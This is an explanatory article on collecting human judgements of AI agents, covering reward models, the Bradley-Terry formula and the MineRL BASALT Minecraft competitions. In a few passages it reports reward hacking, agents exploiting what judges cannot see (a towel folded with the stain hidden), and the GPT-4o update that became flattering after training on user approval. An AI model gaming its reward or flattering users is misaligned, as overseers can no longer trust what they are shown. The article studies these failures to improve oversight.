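# Designing tasks and interfaces for human feedback on the behaviour of AI agents

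## How people's judgements of agents are collected and used

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions in an environment to carry out a task. The environment may be a physics simulator with a robot in it, a video game, a web browser or a folder of code. Human feedback on an agent consists of the judgements people make about its behaviour after watching it or inspecting its results. People may judge that one attempt was better than another, that the task succeeded or failed, or that a certain step was a mistake. Developers use this feedback to train and evaluate agents.

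A person who gives such feedback is a judge, and a non-expert is a judge with no special training in the task's subject or in machine learning. Language models now do some of the same work, as automated judges. A judge may look at a whole run, which is one complete attempt at a task from start to finish, or at a clip, a short stretch of a run. (Research papers usually call these trajectories and segments.)

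### Tasks without a usable automatic score

Reinforcement learning, the standard way of training an agent by trial and error, needs a reward, which is a number that scores the agent's behaviour and that training tries to increase. In chess, the reward follows from the rules, but for many ordinary tasks nobody knows how to write one down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which scaled learning from human comparisons up to modern agents, gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function would often give high scores to behaviour that nobody wanted. Most people can still recognise a clean table, and a later competition in the video game Minecraft likewise used tasks whose results people can judge but whose rewards are hard to write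 down.

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe what usually happens when an agent succeeds too rarely to learn from its successes. The designer adds rewards by hand for things that normally accompany success, and the agent learns to collect those rewards without finishing the job, which is called reward hacking.

Agents that operate computers face the same problem in a milder form, because a program can check some of their tasks. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes one such agent, groups training tasks by how they can be scored. A program scores the games, and a language model compares answers to browsing questions with known correct answers. General desktop work has neither a checker nor a reference answer, so a learned model has to score it. Kovuru and Jannu (2026), in *CoArena*, add that a checker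 written in advance fixes its author's idea of success, whereas in open-ended computer work an acceptable outcome often depends on who asked for it. They have an interest in this argument because they run a platform that offers the alternative, human votes, but the argument can be judged without relying on their word.

Automated checks can disagree with people's judgements even in software, where they ought to work best. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the independent AI evaluator METR, four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark, even after a correction for their own inconsistency. The agents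 dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would, so the result is better evidence about the tests than about the limits of the agents.

Games are a starker example, because a game can work perfectly and still be boring. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), four coding agents built browser games from written specifications. Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same, 59.8 and 59.4 out of 100, on tests of whether the games' code met the specifications. People also played pairs of games without knowing which agent had built each one. Based on their judgements, Kimi K3 had an estimated 26% chance of beating an average opponent, compared with 69% for GPT-6 Astra.

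### The parts of a collection system

*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) presents a platform for collecting feedback on simulated robots, games and driving. Later systems for computer-using agents have much the same parts in the same order: an environment, a recorder, a selector, an interface, a store of answers, and whatever the developer builds from the answers.

The environment is where the agent acts. For judges to compare two agents, the agents must face the same conditions. When a user submits a task on CoArena, the platform draws two agents and starts them at the same time, each in a fresh virtual machine with identical instructions, files, step limit and time limit.

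A recorder saves the trace, the written and visual record of the run. In *OSReward* (2026), a test of automated judges for computer-using agents, each step of a trace contains a screenshot, the agent's written reasoning and its action. An automatic filter removes runs in which the network failed or a website blocked the agent, so that agents aren't marked as failing because of these problems. The filter also saves people from reviewing broken runs. Labelling and rechecking the remaining runs took about 800 hours.

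An agent in training produces far more behaviour than anyone can watch, so a selector picks what the judges see. It may pick at random or favour pairs of behaviours for which current predictions of the judges' answers are least certain.

The judge then sees the material and answers questions about it. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which covers web agents, the judge sees the goal and then each step's reasoning, action and screenshot, which marks the element the agent acted on. The questions cover success, side effects and needless repetition. The CoArena interface replays two runs of the same task and hides the agents' names until the judge has voted. The judge can prefer one run, declare a tie, reject both or abstain.

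The store keeps each answer together with the material it refers to. In a pairwise comparison, a person judges which of two clips, runs or results is better. Yuan and colleagues record each comparison as the two clips and a pair of numbers: (1, 0) if the judge preferred the first, (0, 1) for the second and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), a similar research tool, also translates every kind of answer into one standard format, so a developer can change the interface without rebuilding all the software behind it.

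The developer uses the stored answers to build either a ranking of agents or a reward model, which is trained on those answers to predict how good a piece of behaviour is. With a reward model, the process repeats. The agent is trained on the model's scores, which changes its behaviour. The selector then draws clips of the new behaviour, and the developer uses the judges' answers to those clips to correct the reward model.

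### The Bradley-Terry model

Rankings and reward models mostly rest on the same piece of mathematics. The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a score, *r*, and assumes that the probability of a judge preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose A has a score of 3 and B a score of 2. The probability that a judge prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so judges should prefer A about 73 times in 100. With equal scores the probability is 0.5, and with a gap of 3 it is 0.95. Scores of 103 and 102 would also give 0.73, because only the difference matters. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and a high score means only that judges tend to prefer the behaviour to the alternatives, not that the behaviour was good.

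In practice, the judges' answers are known and the scores have to be estimated. A reward model is usually a neural network that gives each clip a score, often by scoring each step and adding up the results. To fit the model, a training procedure goes through the stored comparisons. For each one, the network scores both clips, and the formula turns the two scores into a predicted probability for each answer. The procedure then assigns a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability predicted for the judge's actual answer. In the case above, the penalty is 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B. The procedure repeatedly adjusts the network to reduce the total penalty, which amounts to making the judges' actual answers as probable as possible. Because the network works from the content of a clip, it can then score clips that no person has seen, so a person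 doesn't have to score every step of training.

The formula can account for disagreement between judges. If they split 73 to 27 on similar pairs, the best-fitting gap is 1. The formula handles careless mistakes less well, because it implies that judges almost never choose the worse option when the gap is large, but people sometimes press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten was random.

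To rank agents, the developer fits one score per agent instead of a network. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this for data analysis. Users uploaded their own data and question, two language models each produced a complete analysis, and the user picked one without seeing the models' names. The formula ranked 12 models from 2,038 votes by 779 users, allowing for the strength of each model's opponents. Such rankings often put the scores on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Claude Opus 5 led GPT-5.6 Sol by 133 points, which means odds of about 2.15 to 1, or 68 wins in 100 comparisons. The 95% interval for that lead was 73 to 196 points, or odds of roughly 1.5 to 3.1. *Remote Labor Index* (2025), which ranks agents on remote-work projects, uses the same scale but fixes the human baseline at 1,000, so readers can compare agents with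 humans as well as with each other.

A single score per agent hides the different reasons users prefer each one. When Sun and colleagues separated the votes by the reason users gave, GPT-5.6 Sol led among votes citing accuracy, and Claude Opus 5 led among votes citing completeness or charts. The overall ranking depends on how often users care about each of these qualities.

### Training an agent and evaluating one

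Errors in judgements have different effects in the two uses. In evaluation, they don't change the agent, but they can lead to wrong conclusions, such as which agent to buy or whether to release one. Collecting more votes mostly fixes random errors, but if the voters share a bias, more votes only measure that bias more precisely. Sun and colleagues found 37 comparisons in which three automated judges agreed that one report had the better charts and the other had the more correct analysis. Users chose the report judged more correct in 15 of them. The sample is small and the automated judges decided which report was more correct, so the result can't settle whether they or the users were right. It is still a reason not to treat a ranking by preference as a ranking by accuracy.

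When people's judgements are used for training, errors in them pass into the reward model, and the agent learns to exploit them. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) explain in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward model learns what people approve of, so where that differs from what is good, training pushes the agent towards what people approve of. A mistake in a few judgements can in this way become a regular part of the agent's behaviour. Missing judgements can do similar harm. In the 2017 experiments described in DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, an agent whose feedback stopped early learned to hit a ball back and forth without ever winning or losing the point, because the reward model overrated situations that no one had judged.

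Some developers use a reward model without retraining the agent. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a reward model trained on people's preferences between plans for repairing harm an agent has done. The system generates several plans and carries out the one with the highest score. The agent does not learn from wrong scores, but choosing the highest-scoring plan still favours plans that the model happens to overrate.

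In one incident, involving a chatbot rather than an agent, users' judgements failed both as a training signal and as a pre-release test. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this probably helped to weaken the main reward, which had been holding back the model's tendency to flatter and agree. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but a few expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the users' response, then began withdrawing it four days after the rollout started. The trial was unlikely to catch the fault because it measured much the same approval that had helped to cause it.

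### How a judgement goes wrong

Based on Casper and colleagues' account of why oversight is hard, judges can make errors for three reasons: they may not know enough to assess the work, may not see the relevant facts, or may not have enough time or attention.

Evaluators' lack of knowledge is the hardest problem to fix. In one DSArena comparison of two survival analysis reports, the user preferred the one with stronger charts. Two of the automated judges preferred the other because it handled incomplete observations properly and did not treat a non-significant result as proof of no difference. A user without training in statistics would have had no reason to notice either point. Extra time may not help. Casper and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries.

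A judge can also know the subject well but not see what matters. Bai and colleagues had an automated judge rate games from short, silent recordings of key moments. It rated Kimi K3's games well above those of another model, GLM-5.3, but people who played whole sessions did not.

Even careful judges have limited time and attention. *Remote Labor Index* gave its evaluators a soft limit of 20 minutes to compare an agent's project with a human's, and 30 minutes to compare two agents' projects, which involved opening more files. Judges who are paid a fixed sum per answer also have a reason to hurry.

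Measuring any of these errors requires ground truth, which is the correct verdict on a run, known independently of the judge being tested. Ground truth is not always available. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that their projects had adopted years before. Part of the gap may be because they worked without their usual automated checks, but METR attributed some of it to differences of taste. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) note in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that a true reward may not exist for matters of taste, in which case two judges can disagree without either being wrong.

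### Legibility and realism

A builder can reduce these errors by choosing what the agent does and what the judge sees. Legibility is how easily a judge can tell, from what they see, whether the agent did well. Realism is how closely a task and its setting match the agent's intended use. A builder wants both, but the two can conflict.

In a constructed example, an agent has to cancel a duplicate order. In one version, a practice shop lists two identical orders on a single page. After the run only one is left, so anybody can see that the agent succeeded. In the other version, which is far closer to the work a firm would hand over, the agent uses a firm's purchasing system with four thousand open orders. Two of them match in every item, but an e-mail from three weeks earlier shows that the second was for another warehouse. The real duplicate is further down the list under a different supplier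 code. The last screen reads "order cancelled" whichever order the agent picks, so a judge who sees only that screen will approve nearly every run, right or wrong.

Going back to the practice shop would make the verdicts reliable again, but they would be weak evidence about the firm. The builder could also keep the realistic task and show the judge the e-mail and both orders. That restores much of the legibility, but it adds reading time, and somebody has to know beforehand which documents matter. Metz and colleagues describe a related trade-off in the display itself, where a faithful account of what a model did has to be abstracted or filtered before a person can follow it, and either step leaves something out.

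## Choosing a task that a non-expert can judge

A builder can prevent many errors of judgement before designing any interface by choosing a task that suits the judges. Non-experts are most likely to judge a task well if it meets five criteria: they can recognise success without being able to do the task themselves, the outcome is visible, the instruction fits in a sentence or two, everyday knowledge is enough, and each attempt is quick to watch. Each criterion also excludes some useful tasks, so the builder has to decide which ones to relax.

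### Five tests and their costs

Someone who can't juggle can still see a robot drop a ball. When success is easier to recognise than to achieve, the builder can recruit judges who can't do the task well, and they can still judge the agent if it becomes better than they are. But non-experts can often judge only part of the result. A person who can't program can confirm that a new booking page takes a booking, but won't notice that the code stores passwords unprotected. The builder then has to check the rest some other way, or accept that the feedback doesn't cover it.

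Judges don't have to guess when they can see the outcome. They can see whether a robot has folded a towel, but a change to a backup schedule has no visible effect until a disk fails. Sometimes the builder can fix this by making the agent display its work as part of the task. However, judges reward what they can see, so an agent trained on their answers may learn to fold the towel with the stain on the inside, and it isn't penalized for damage they can't see.

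Judges have to remember the instruction while they watch the agent, which is easier when it has few conditions. A short instruction also makes it practical to give developers and judges exactly the same wording, so that judges don't apply a standard the developers never saw. But short instructions leave out whatever their writer takes for granted. For example, "Build a house in this village" doesn't forbid taking the stone from a neighbour's wall. Unless the writer adds that condition, which makes the instruction longer, each judge has to decide alone whether the wall matters.

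Choosing tasks that people can judge with everyday knowledge makes judges cheaper and easier to find, but it excludes most of the work that firms pay specialists to do. When a task requires specialist knowledge, non-experts tend to do what the user comparing survival analyses in the previous section may have done, and choose the better charts over the better statistics. Everyday knowledge also varies between groups of people. The rules of Minecraft, for example, are familiar to millions of players but obscure to everyone else.

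Shorter viewing times yield more judgements for the same money. A judge can give twelve judgements in an hour at five minutes each, but only two at half an hour each. Short tasks, however, leave out long-range planning and any consequence that takes time to appear. The work itself can take longer than the viewing. An agent could spend all night sorting a photo collection that a judge inspects in three minutes, provided that nothing important happened during the sorting.

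### Four tasks in Minecraft

The MineRL BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) competitions of 2021 and 2022 are a good case for trying out these tests, because the organisers published their instructions, judging page and own criticisms, along with the judges' answers. Each team submitted agents for four tasks in Minecraft, a game in which players explore a landscape made of blocks, gather materials and build things. People watched videos of the agents and decided which had done better.

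In the cave task, the agent starts on a plain and has three minutes to find a cave and stop inside it. It may not dig its own. In the waterfall task, it starts in the mountains with a bucket of water and has five minutes to make a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it. In the pen task, it starts in a village and has five minutes to build an animal pen next to a house and get at least two animals of the same kind into it. In the house task, it has twelve minutes to build a new house in the style of the village without harming the village. It must then give a brief tour, turning slowly so that all the walls and the roof are visible.

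None of the tasks comes with a reward function. In the original proposal, *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) chose tasks for which they expected a reward to be hard to write by hand. Nobody has a formula for a beautiful waterfall or for the style of a village. Other parts of the tasks are hard to write a reward for because of a competition rule. The game software stores the position of every animal and fence post, so a program with access to that information could count the animals in a pen. The organisers banned entrants from extracting it, reasoning that a developer working in the real world usually has no perfect simulator to consult.

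They also wanted a game in which the agent can't easily infer the goal from the game itself. In many Atari games, an agent that fails to play properly gets stuck or dies, so agents driven only by curiosity often reach high scores without any reward. Such a game is easy to judge but a poor test of learning from people, because the agent can work out what to do without them. Minecraft players pursue many different goals, and an agent can't tell from the landscape that its current goal is a waterfall.

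Minecraft has no camera, so in 2021 the organisers had the agent throw a snowball to take its picture. In 2022 the agent pressed the Escape key instead, which also ended the run, and the last frame of the video served as the photograph. Judges could therefore assess the picture without extra software. The agent also had to decide when it had finished. This mattered in the cave task too, because an agent that wanders into a cave and out again has not shown that it recognises one.

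Even people did not always follow this convention. The organisers paid experienced players to record demonstrations, and *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) later released these with the judges' answers. It reports that in 67 of the 5,466 recordings of the cave task, the player reached a cave and went on exploring instead of stopping. In several waterfall recordings, the player finished the waterfall and then stared at it until time ran out. A builder can discover misunderstandings like these with little effort by having a few people try a task before any agent does. These trials also show roughly how long a successful attempt takes to watch. The demonstrations averaged 60 seconds for the cave, 84 for the waterfall, 119 for the pen and 391 for the house.

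The cave task comes closest to passing all five tests. Its instruction is two sentences long, and a successful run can be over in a minute. The waterfall task passes most of them, but judging it also depends on taste. The pen task's instruction has eight sentences, covering the permitted animals, the gate, what to do with strays and the safety of the village. The house task takes the longest to watch, and judging the house's style means looking at the neighbouring houses too. Judging any of the four takes more than everyday knowledge, since the organisers required judges to have played Minecraft for at least five hours.

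### The judging page

For the 2022 competition, the organisers recruited judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, and screened them with a quiz on the game. The judging page showed the task description above two side-by-side videos of different players attempting the task from the same starting point in the same world. Judges could also open example videos of good attempts, with explanations of what made them good.

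Judges answered three kinds of question below the videos. The factual questions were about each player separately, for example whether the player had created a waterfall and whether the video ended with the player looking at it. It mattered that the wording specified a waterfall the player had constructed, because the simple imitation agent that the organisers supplied in 2021 had learned to walk up to waterfalls but seldom made one. The comparative questions covered points such as which player chose the better location, took the better picture or seemed more human-like, and judges could answer left, right, draw or not applicable. Finally, judges chose the better player overall, or a draw, and justified the choice in at least 100 characters. The organisers used these reasons to detect careless work.

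The mix of factual and comparative questions depended on the task. The pen needed six factual questions because an observer can check most of its requirements, such as whether the enclosure would hold animals, whether it contained two of the same kind, and whether it had a gate. The house had only one factual question, about harm to the village, and seven comparative ones, including which house better matched the village's style and which looked better.

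### What the judges' answers cost and what they showed

The published data contain 3,049 comparisons by 65 workers, who spent 273 hours on them, or about 5.4 minutes per comparison. The organisers had expected each comparison to take 15 minutes and paid $3.75 for it, so the workers earned over $40 an hour. The organisers spent $14,849 in total on data collection, or about $4.87 per comparison kept.

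| Task | Agent's time limit | Comparisons | Average judging time | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 3 min | 722 | 5.0 min | 28% |
| Waterfall | 5 min | 682 | 4.9 min | 31% |
| Animal pen | 5 min | 914 | 5.3 min | 44% |
| Village house | 12 min | 731 | 6.3 min | 44% |

Judging time grew much less than the time limits. If two agents used their full twelve minutes on the house, a judge who played both videos at once at normal speed would need twelve minutes, about twice the average judging time. Some agents may have finished early, so the averages don't prove that judges skipped ahead. But a designer should worry about skipping in a task where the agent must not harm the village at any point, because the harm may be in the part that nobody watched.

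To turn the comparisons into scores, the organisers used TrueSkill, a rating system that does much the same job as the Bradley-Terry model and also estimates how uncertain each rating is. They then put the ratings for each task on a common scale:

normalised score = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

Here *x* is a competitor's rating, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the competitors' ratings on that task. A score of 0 is average. The divisor has a lower limit of 1 to handle tasks on which all the agents behave alike. If the ratings on one task differed by only a few hundredths, dividing by their standard deviation would spread them out as widely as the ratings on any other task, and chance differences could decide the competition.

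Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, a retrospective on the 2022 competition, reported these scores:

| Competitor | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human expert 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
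| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Imitation baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random agent | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

On all four tasks, the judges scored the two humans far above every agent and the random agent lowest. The scores would not have separated like this if the judges had clicked at random or misunderstood the tasks. This is a weak check, though, because an expert is very easy to tell apart from an agent pressing random keys. Developers usually want to rank the middling agents, which differ much less.

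GoUp won with a mixture of machine learning and scripts. The team trained image detectors to find caves, animals and flat ground, and scripted fixed sequences of actions for building pillars, walls and doors. In the discussion under *BASALT*, the post that introduced the benchmark on the forum LessWrong, the organiser Rohin Shah had predicted that hand-written rules would not be enough without a great deal of effort. He also admitted that the four tasks might turn out simple enough for such rules even if real work was not. The scripts won but still fell well short of the humans, so his prediction was partly right. For a builder, the result suggests another drawback of choosing tasks that are easy to judge, because a fixed goal with a visible end state is also easier to script.

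### Splitting "better" into factual questions

In one waterfall comparison, neither player finished, and the judge chose the one on the right because "at least they seemed to know how to navigate". That is a sensible reason to prefer that player, but a developer who saw only the vote might count the result as a success. The answers to the factual questions show that the waterfall was missing.

They also helped to locate faults. In the dataset paper, Milani and colleagues found that GoUp created waterfalls at a rate closer to the humans' than its other results would suggest, but did much worse at choosing a location and taking the picture. Judging only whether it made a waterfall would have hidden this. In the cave task, the judges thought GoUp searched reasonably well and reached places where caves were likely, yet it often failed to find one. Milani and colleagues suspected the system's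 cave detector, and that suspicion is far more useful to a developer than a score of 0.31.

The random agent is a check on the questions themselves. It should score badly on all of them except the one about harm to the village, because an agent that achieves nothing rarely damages anything. This exception shows the risk of using a single factual question as a training reward, since an agent rewarded only for leaving the village unharmed could get full marks by standing still.

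Asking more questions has limits. Shah and colleagues planned from the start to use the questions to explain low scores, but acknowledged that judges might also be influenced by features that no question covered. Some questions are also vague. The page didn't specify whether a "human-like" player was one who resembles an expert or one who fumbles like a beginner. Even the factual answers are judgements rather than ground truth, since a judge who missed an attack on a villager will report that there was none.

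### What went wrong

The organisers' most basic difficulty was that the agents weren't good enough for the tasks. In 2021 judges declared a draw in 80% of comparisons. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, reported that nobody made much progress on the house task and that all the entries received similar scores for it. Even the cave task, which was meant to be the easy one, was hard. If both agents fail in the same way, a judge who understands the task perfectly still has little to report. Before settling on a task, a designer should look at what current agents do with it, and choose one on which some attempts get visibly further than others.

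In 2022 the share of draws fell to between 28% and 44%. Entrants that year could start from VPT, a model OpenAI had trained on videos of people playing Minecraft, and all the agents could at least find their way around. The organisers had also replaced a small pool of contractors with crowd workers, so they couldn't tell how much of the change came from the agents rather than the judges. Draws remained most common for the pen and the house, and the organisers collected extra comparisons for both to get stable rankings. According to Milani and colleagues, the agents differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and whether their actions were coherent. The rankings on the hardest tasks may therefore depend more on how sensibly an agent seemed to behave than on how well it built a house.

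Close results were unreliable. The top three teams of 2021 had average scores of 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and the organisers thought a second round of judging could plausibly have put them in a different order. Scores from different years were also not comparable, because the pool of agents was different.

Human judging was also slow and expensive. The organisers had budgeted about $100 per submission for the final evaluation, too much to repeat regularly. During the competition, entrants relied for feedback on a public leaderboard based on comparisons that they and other volunteers supplied. It received too few comparisons to be reliable, and its ranking was completely different from the final one. Teams therefore spent months without a good way to tell whether a change had improved their agent. The organisers finished the final evaluation only about a week before the workshop where the results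 were due, and advised anyone repeating the exercise to allow three months.

Although people could judge the tasks, the best teams did not learn from those judgements. None of the top teams in 2021 used live human feedback in training. The third-placed team, NotYourRL, planned to train a reward model on human comparisons but ran short of time and generated the answers by rule instead. For example, a clip from a human demonstration always beat one from the agent, and a later clip beat an earlier one. The reward model predicted these answers with over 80% accuracy, but the agent's behaviour didn't visibly improve, and the team left the model out of its entry. In 2022 the team KAIROS did learn from people's comparisons of videos. It won a research prize and finished ninth, slightly below the imitation baseline. These two attempts are weak evidence about the value of human feedback in general,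 but they show that choosing a task people can judge is not enough to make learning from their feedback succeed.

### Later agents on the same tasks

Milani and colleagues released their data so that researchers could add a new agent without judging the old ones again, and they recommended that people do the final evaluation. Later work has followed this only in part. Malato, Leopold and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset*, used the BASALT demonstrations to build an agent that looks up similar situations and copies what the player did. They reported that it beat agents trained by imitation in accuracy and in a "perceptual evaluation".

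Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, replaced the pairwise judgements with fixed criteria. Their agent, Mirror, generates a video of what should happen next, then infers which keys and mouse movements would produce it. They tested it in the 11 worlds of the 2022 evaluation, alongside the earlier entries. An agent passed the cave task if it entered a cave or ravine, and the waterfall task if it placed the water and had the waterfall in view in the last frame. Mirror succeeded on 82% of its cave attempts and 36% of its waterfall attempts, or 91% and 45% when the researchers also trained it on records of human players' actions. Humans succeeded on 95% and 100%. Neither Mirror nor any other agent that had learned its behaviour completed a pen or a house.

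Unlike the 2022 scores, success rates like these can be interpreted without reference to other agents, and another laboratory can reproduce them. But the waterfall task no longer includes the word "beautiful", and the photograph matters less, because an agent also passed if it happened to be facing the waterfall when time ran out. Ryu and colleagues also credited GoUp's scripts with 91% on the house, close to the humans' 100%, whereas the 2022 judges had scored GoUp more than one unit below either human. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is consistent with scripts that reliably build something that counts as a house, though not as good a house as people build.

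### Making an unjudgeable task judgeable

One way to make a task easier for a non-expert to judge is to provide something to compare the result with. In the building tasks of *MineLand* (2024), another Minecraft simulator, the judge sees a picture of a blueprint next to a picture of what the agents built, and scores the match from 1 to 5. The judge doesn't need to know how to build or what makes a good monument. However, the task no longer tests design, because an agent that improves on the blueprint gets a lower score than one that copies it.

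The builder can also have people check the task itself. For *MineExplorer* (2026), annotators watched a video of Claude Opus 4.6 attempting each task and judged whether the agent had completed each step. They also rated whether the scene allowed a fair evaluation, and looked for steps that the designers had left out. If a missing step isn't caught early, judges may blame the agent for a fault in the task.

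For an example outside games, suppose a charity wants an agent to reorganise the 30,000 files on its shared drive so that staff can find things. The task has a short instruction but fails nearly every other test. A non-expert comparing two reorganised versions would see two neat sets of folders and not know which was better, because that depends on what the staff will be looking for next month and what they call it.

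The builder could replace the drive with a practice drive containing 60 files that most people would recognise, such as gas bills, a volunteer rota, minutes of meetings and photographs of a summer fair. The instruction becomes: "Sort these files into folders so that a new volunteer can find them. Don't delete anything." A program checks that all 60 files are still there, so the judge doesn't have to count them. The judge then searches both versions for last March's gas bill, the current rota and a picture of the cake stall. Half the judges start with one version and half with the other, because the second search is likely to be easier. The factual questions are whether the judge found each item and whether any folder name was confusing. The comparative question is which version the judge would rather give to a new volunteer, which the judge can answer from having searched both rather than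 by guessing. The whole comparison might take five minutes.

The new task leaves out much of what made the original difficult. An agent can read 60 files in full, but with 30,000 it may have to guess from names and dates. The practice drive doesn't include problems like four drafts of the same grant application, where only the finance officer knows which one was sent. Moving its files doesn't break links in other documents or lock anyone out. The judges are also unfamiliar with the drive, whereas the staff may have learned over ten years exactly where everything is in the old mess. A tidy system that suits a new volunteer could slow them down.

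## Choosing the clips and pairs a judge compares

After settling on a task, a builder chooses how much of a run to show a judge and which clips to put side by side. A single frame takes the least time to look at, but it shows no movement, so a judge can't tell whether a robot in mid-air is jumping or falling. A whole run shows everything but takes the longest to watch. Short clips are a compromise between the two.

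Long clips also make it harder for a reward model to learn which moment mattered. The reward model usually adds up its scores for the steps, so a comparison only shows which clip should have the higher total. Training under the Bradley-Terry model pushes the score of every step in the preferred clip up equally, and the score of every step in the other clip down equally. If a judge prefers a clip because of a good landing that lasts five steps, the landing receives a fifth of the credit in a 25-step clip but only 1/200 in a 1,000-step run. The rest goes to steps that may have had nothing to do with the judge's choice. The reward model can still learn from other comparisons that the landing mattered, but it needs more of them.

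### The 2017 experiments

Some earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs, but Christiano and colleagues used clips of 1 to 2 seconds. They estimated that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as that earlier work, using less than ten times as much human time.

Their judges were mostly contractors, who read one or two sentences about the task and then compared pairs of clips. For each pair, they could choose either clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The researchers kept the ties but discarded the pairs marked "can't tell". Judges took 3 to 5 seconds per answer on average. Each of the eight simulated robot tasks used 700 answers, which would take 35 to 58 minutes at that speed.

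Judges gave 5,500 answers for each of the seven Atari games. That would take 4.6 hours at 3 seconds per answer or 7.6 hours at 5 seconds. No experiment needed more than about 5 hours of human time, so the judges must have worked near the faster speed. The researchers estimated that 5 hours would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. The judges saw only about half of one percent of an Atari agent's training, since 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips cover 275,000 of its 50 million steps.

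Because the clips came from the middle of runs, the two in a pair usually started from different situations. Judges were instructed to ignore how the agent had got there, including how many lives it had left, and to consider only what happened in the clip. If the agent was already dead when the clip began, they were to treat its play as average. If judges had marked down a clip for a mistake made before it started, the reward model would have learned to give lower reward to the steps in the clip.

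On the robot tasks, the agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. The researchers also trained agents on answers from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Depending on the task, one of the program's answers was worth one to two human answers. On one task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant, people's answers worked better than the program's, apparently because the instructions asked judges to prefer a robot that was standing upright. These comparisons are rough, since each human result came from a single training run and one of the researchers judged two of the eight tasks.

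Results on the games were more mixed. Agents trained on people's answers often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer answers from the program. In Enduro, a driving game, judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent did better than one trained by the same method on the game's own score. In Qbert, where the player hops between blocks to change their colour, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level. The researchers suspected that short clips of this game were confusing and hard to evaluate.

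In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright each time, although no reward existed for this behaviour. It learned from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour, or under 4 seconds each. Another 800 comparisons taught a running robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 taught an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. These results show that clips this short can carry enough information to teach a backflip, but they don't show that a non-expert could have taught one, because the researchers judged all three behaviours themselves.

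The assumption that one answer in ten was random changes the Bradley-Terry formula slightly. If the plain formula gives a probability of P, the adjusted prediction is

P′ = 0.9 × P + 0.05

The adjusted formula assumes that 10% of answers are random, though this rate was not measured. Half of those answers would pick the clip in question, which gives the 0.05. The model never predicts an answer with more than 95% confidence, however large the gap between two clips. If the gap is 6 points and the judge picks the worse clip, the penalty is 6.0 under the plain formula but 2.95 under the adjusted one, so a single mistake on an obvious pair distorts the model much less.

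The researchers also removed hints about the task from the environments. A robot simulation normally stops when the robot falls over, and a game stops when the player dies, so an agent might learn to avoid both without any help from a judge. The researchers hid these endings from the agents. They also used black patches to cover the score in all seven games, the count of enemy ships in one game, and the speedometer in another. In the robot tasks, they also removed a penalty for using large forces at the joints from the true reward, because a judge can't see forces in a video. A builder who wants to know how much an agent has learned from people needs to check for similar problems, though one who only wants a working agent may prefer to keep the extra hints.

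### Finding the right length

Christiano and colleagues tested their choice of clips by replacing them with single frames on the robot tasks, keeping the number of comparisons at 700. Performance differed greatly, and they concluded that frames would have needed significantly more comparisons to match clips. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame. The answers in this test came from the program, so it shows how much a reward model can learn from frames and clips, but not how hard people find them to compare.

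Judges needed a while just to understand the situation in very short clips, so shortening them further saved little time. Beyond a certain length, answering time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The researchers tried to choose the shortest clip length at which this proportional growth held.

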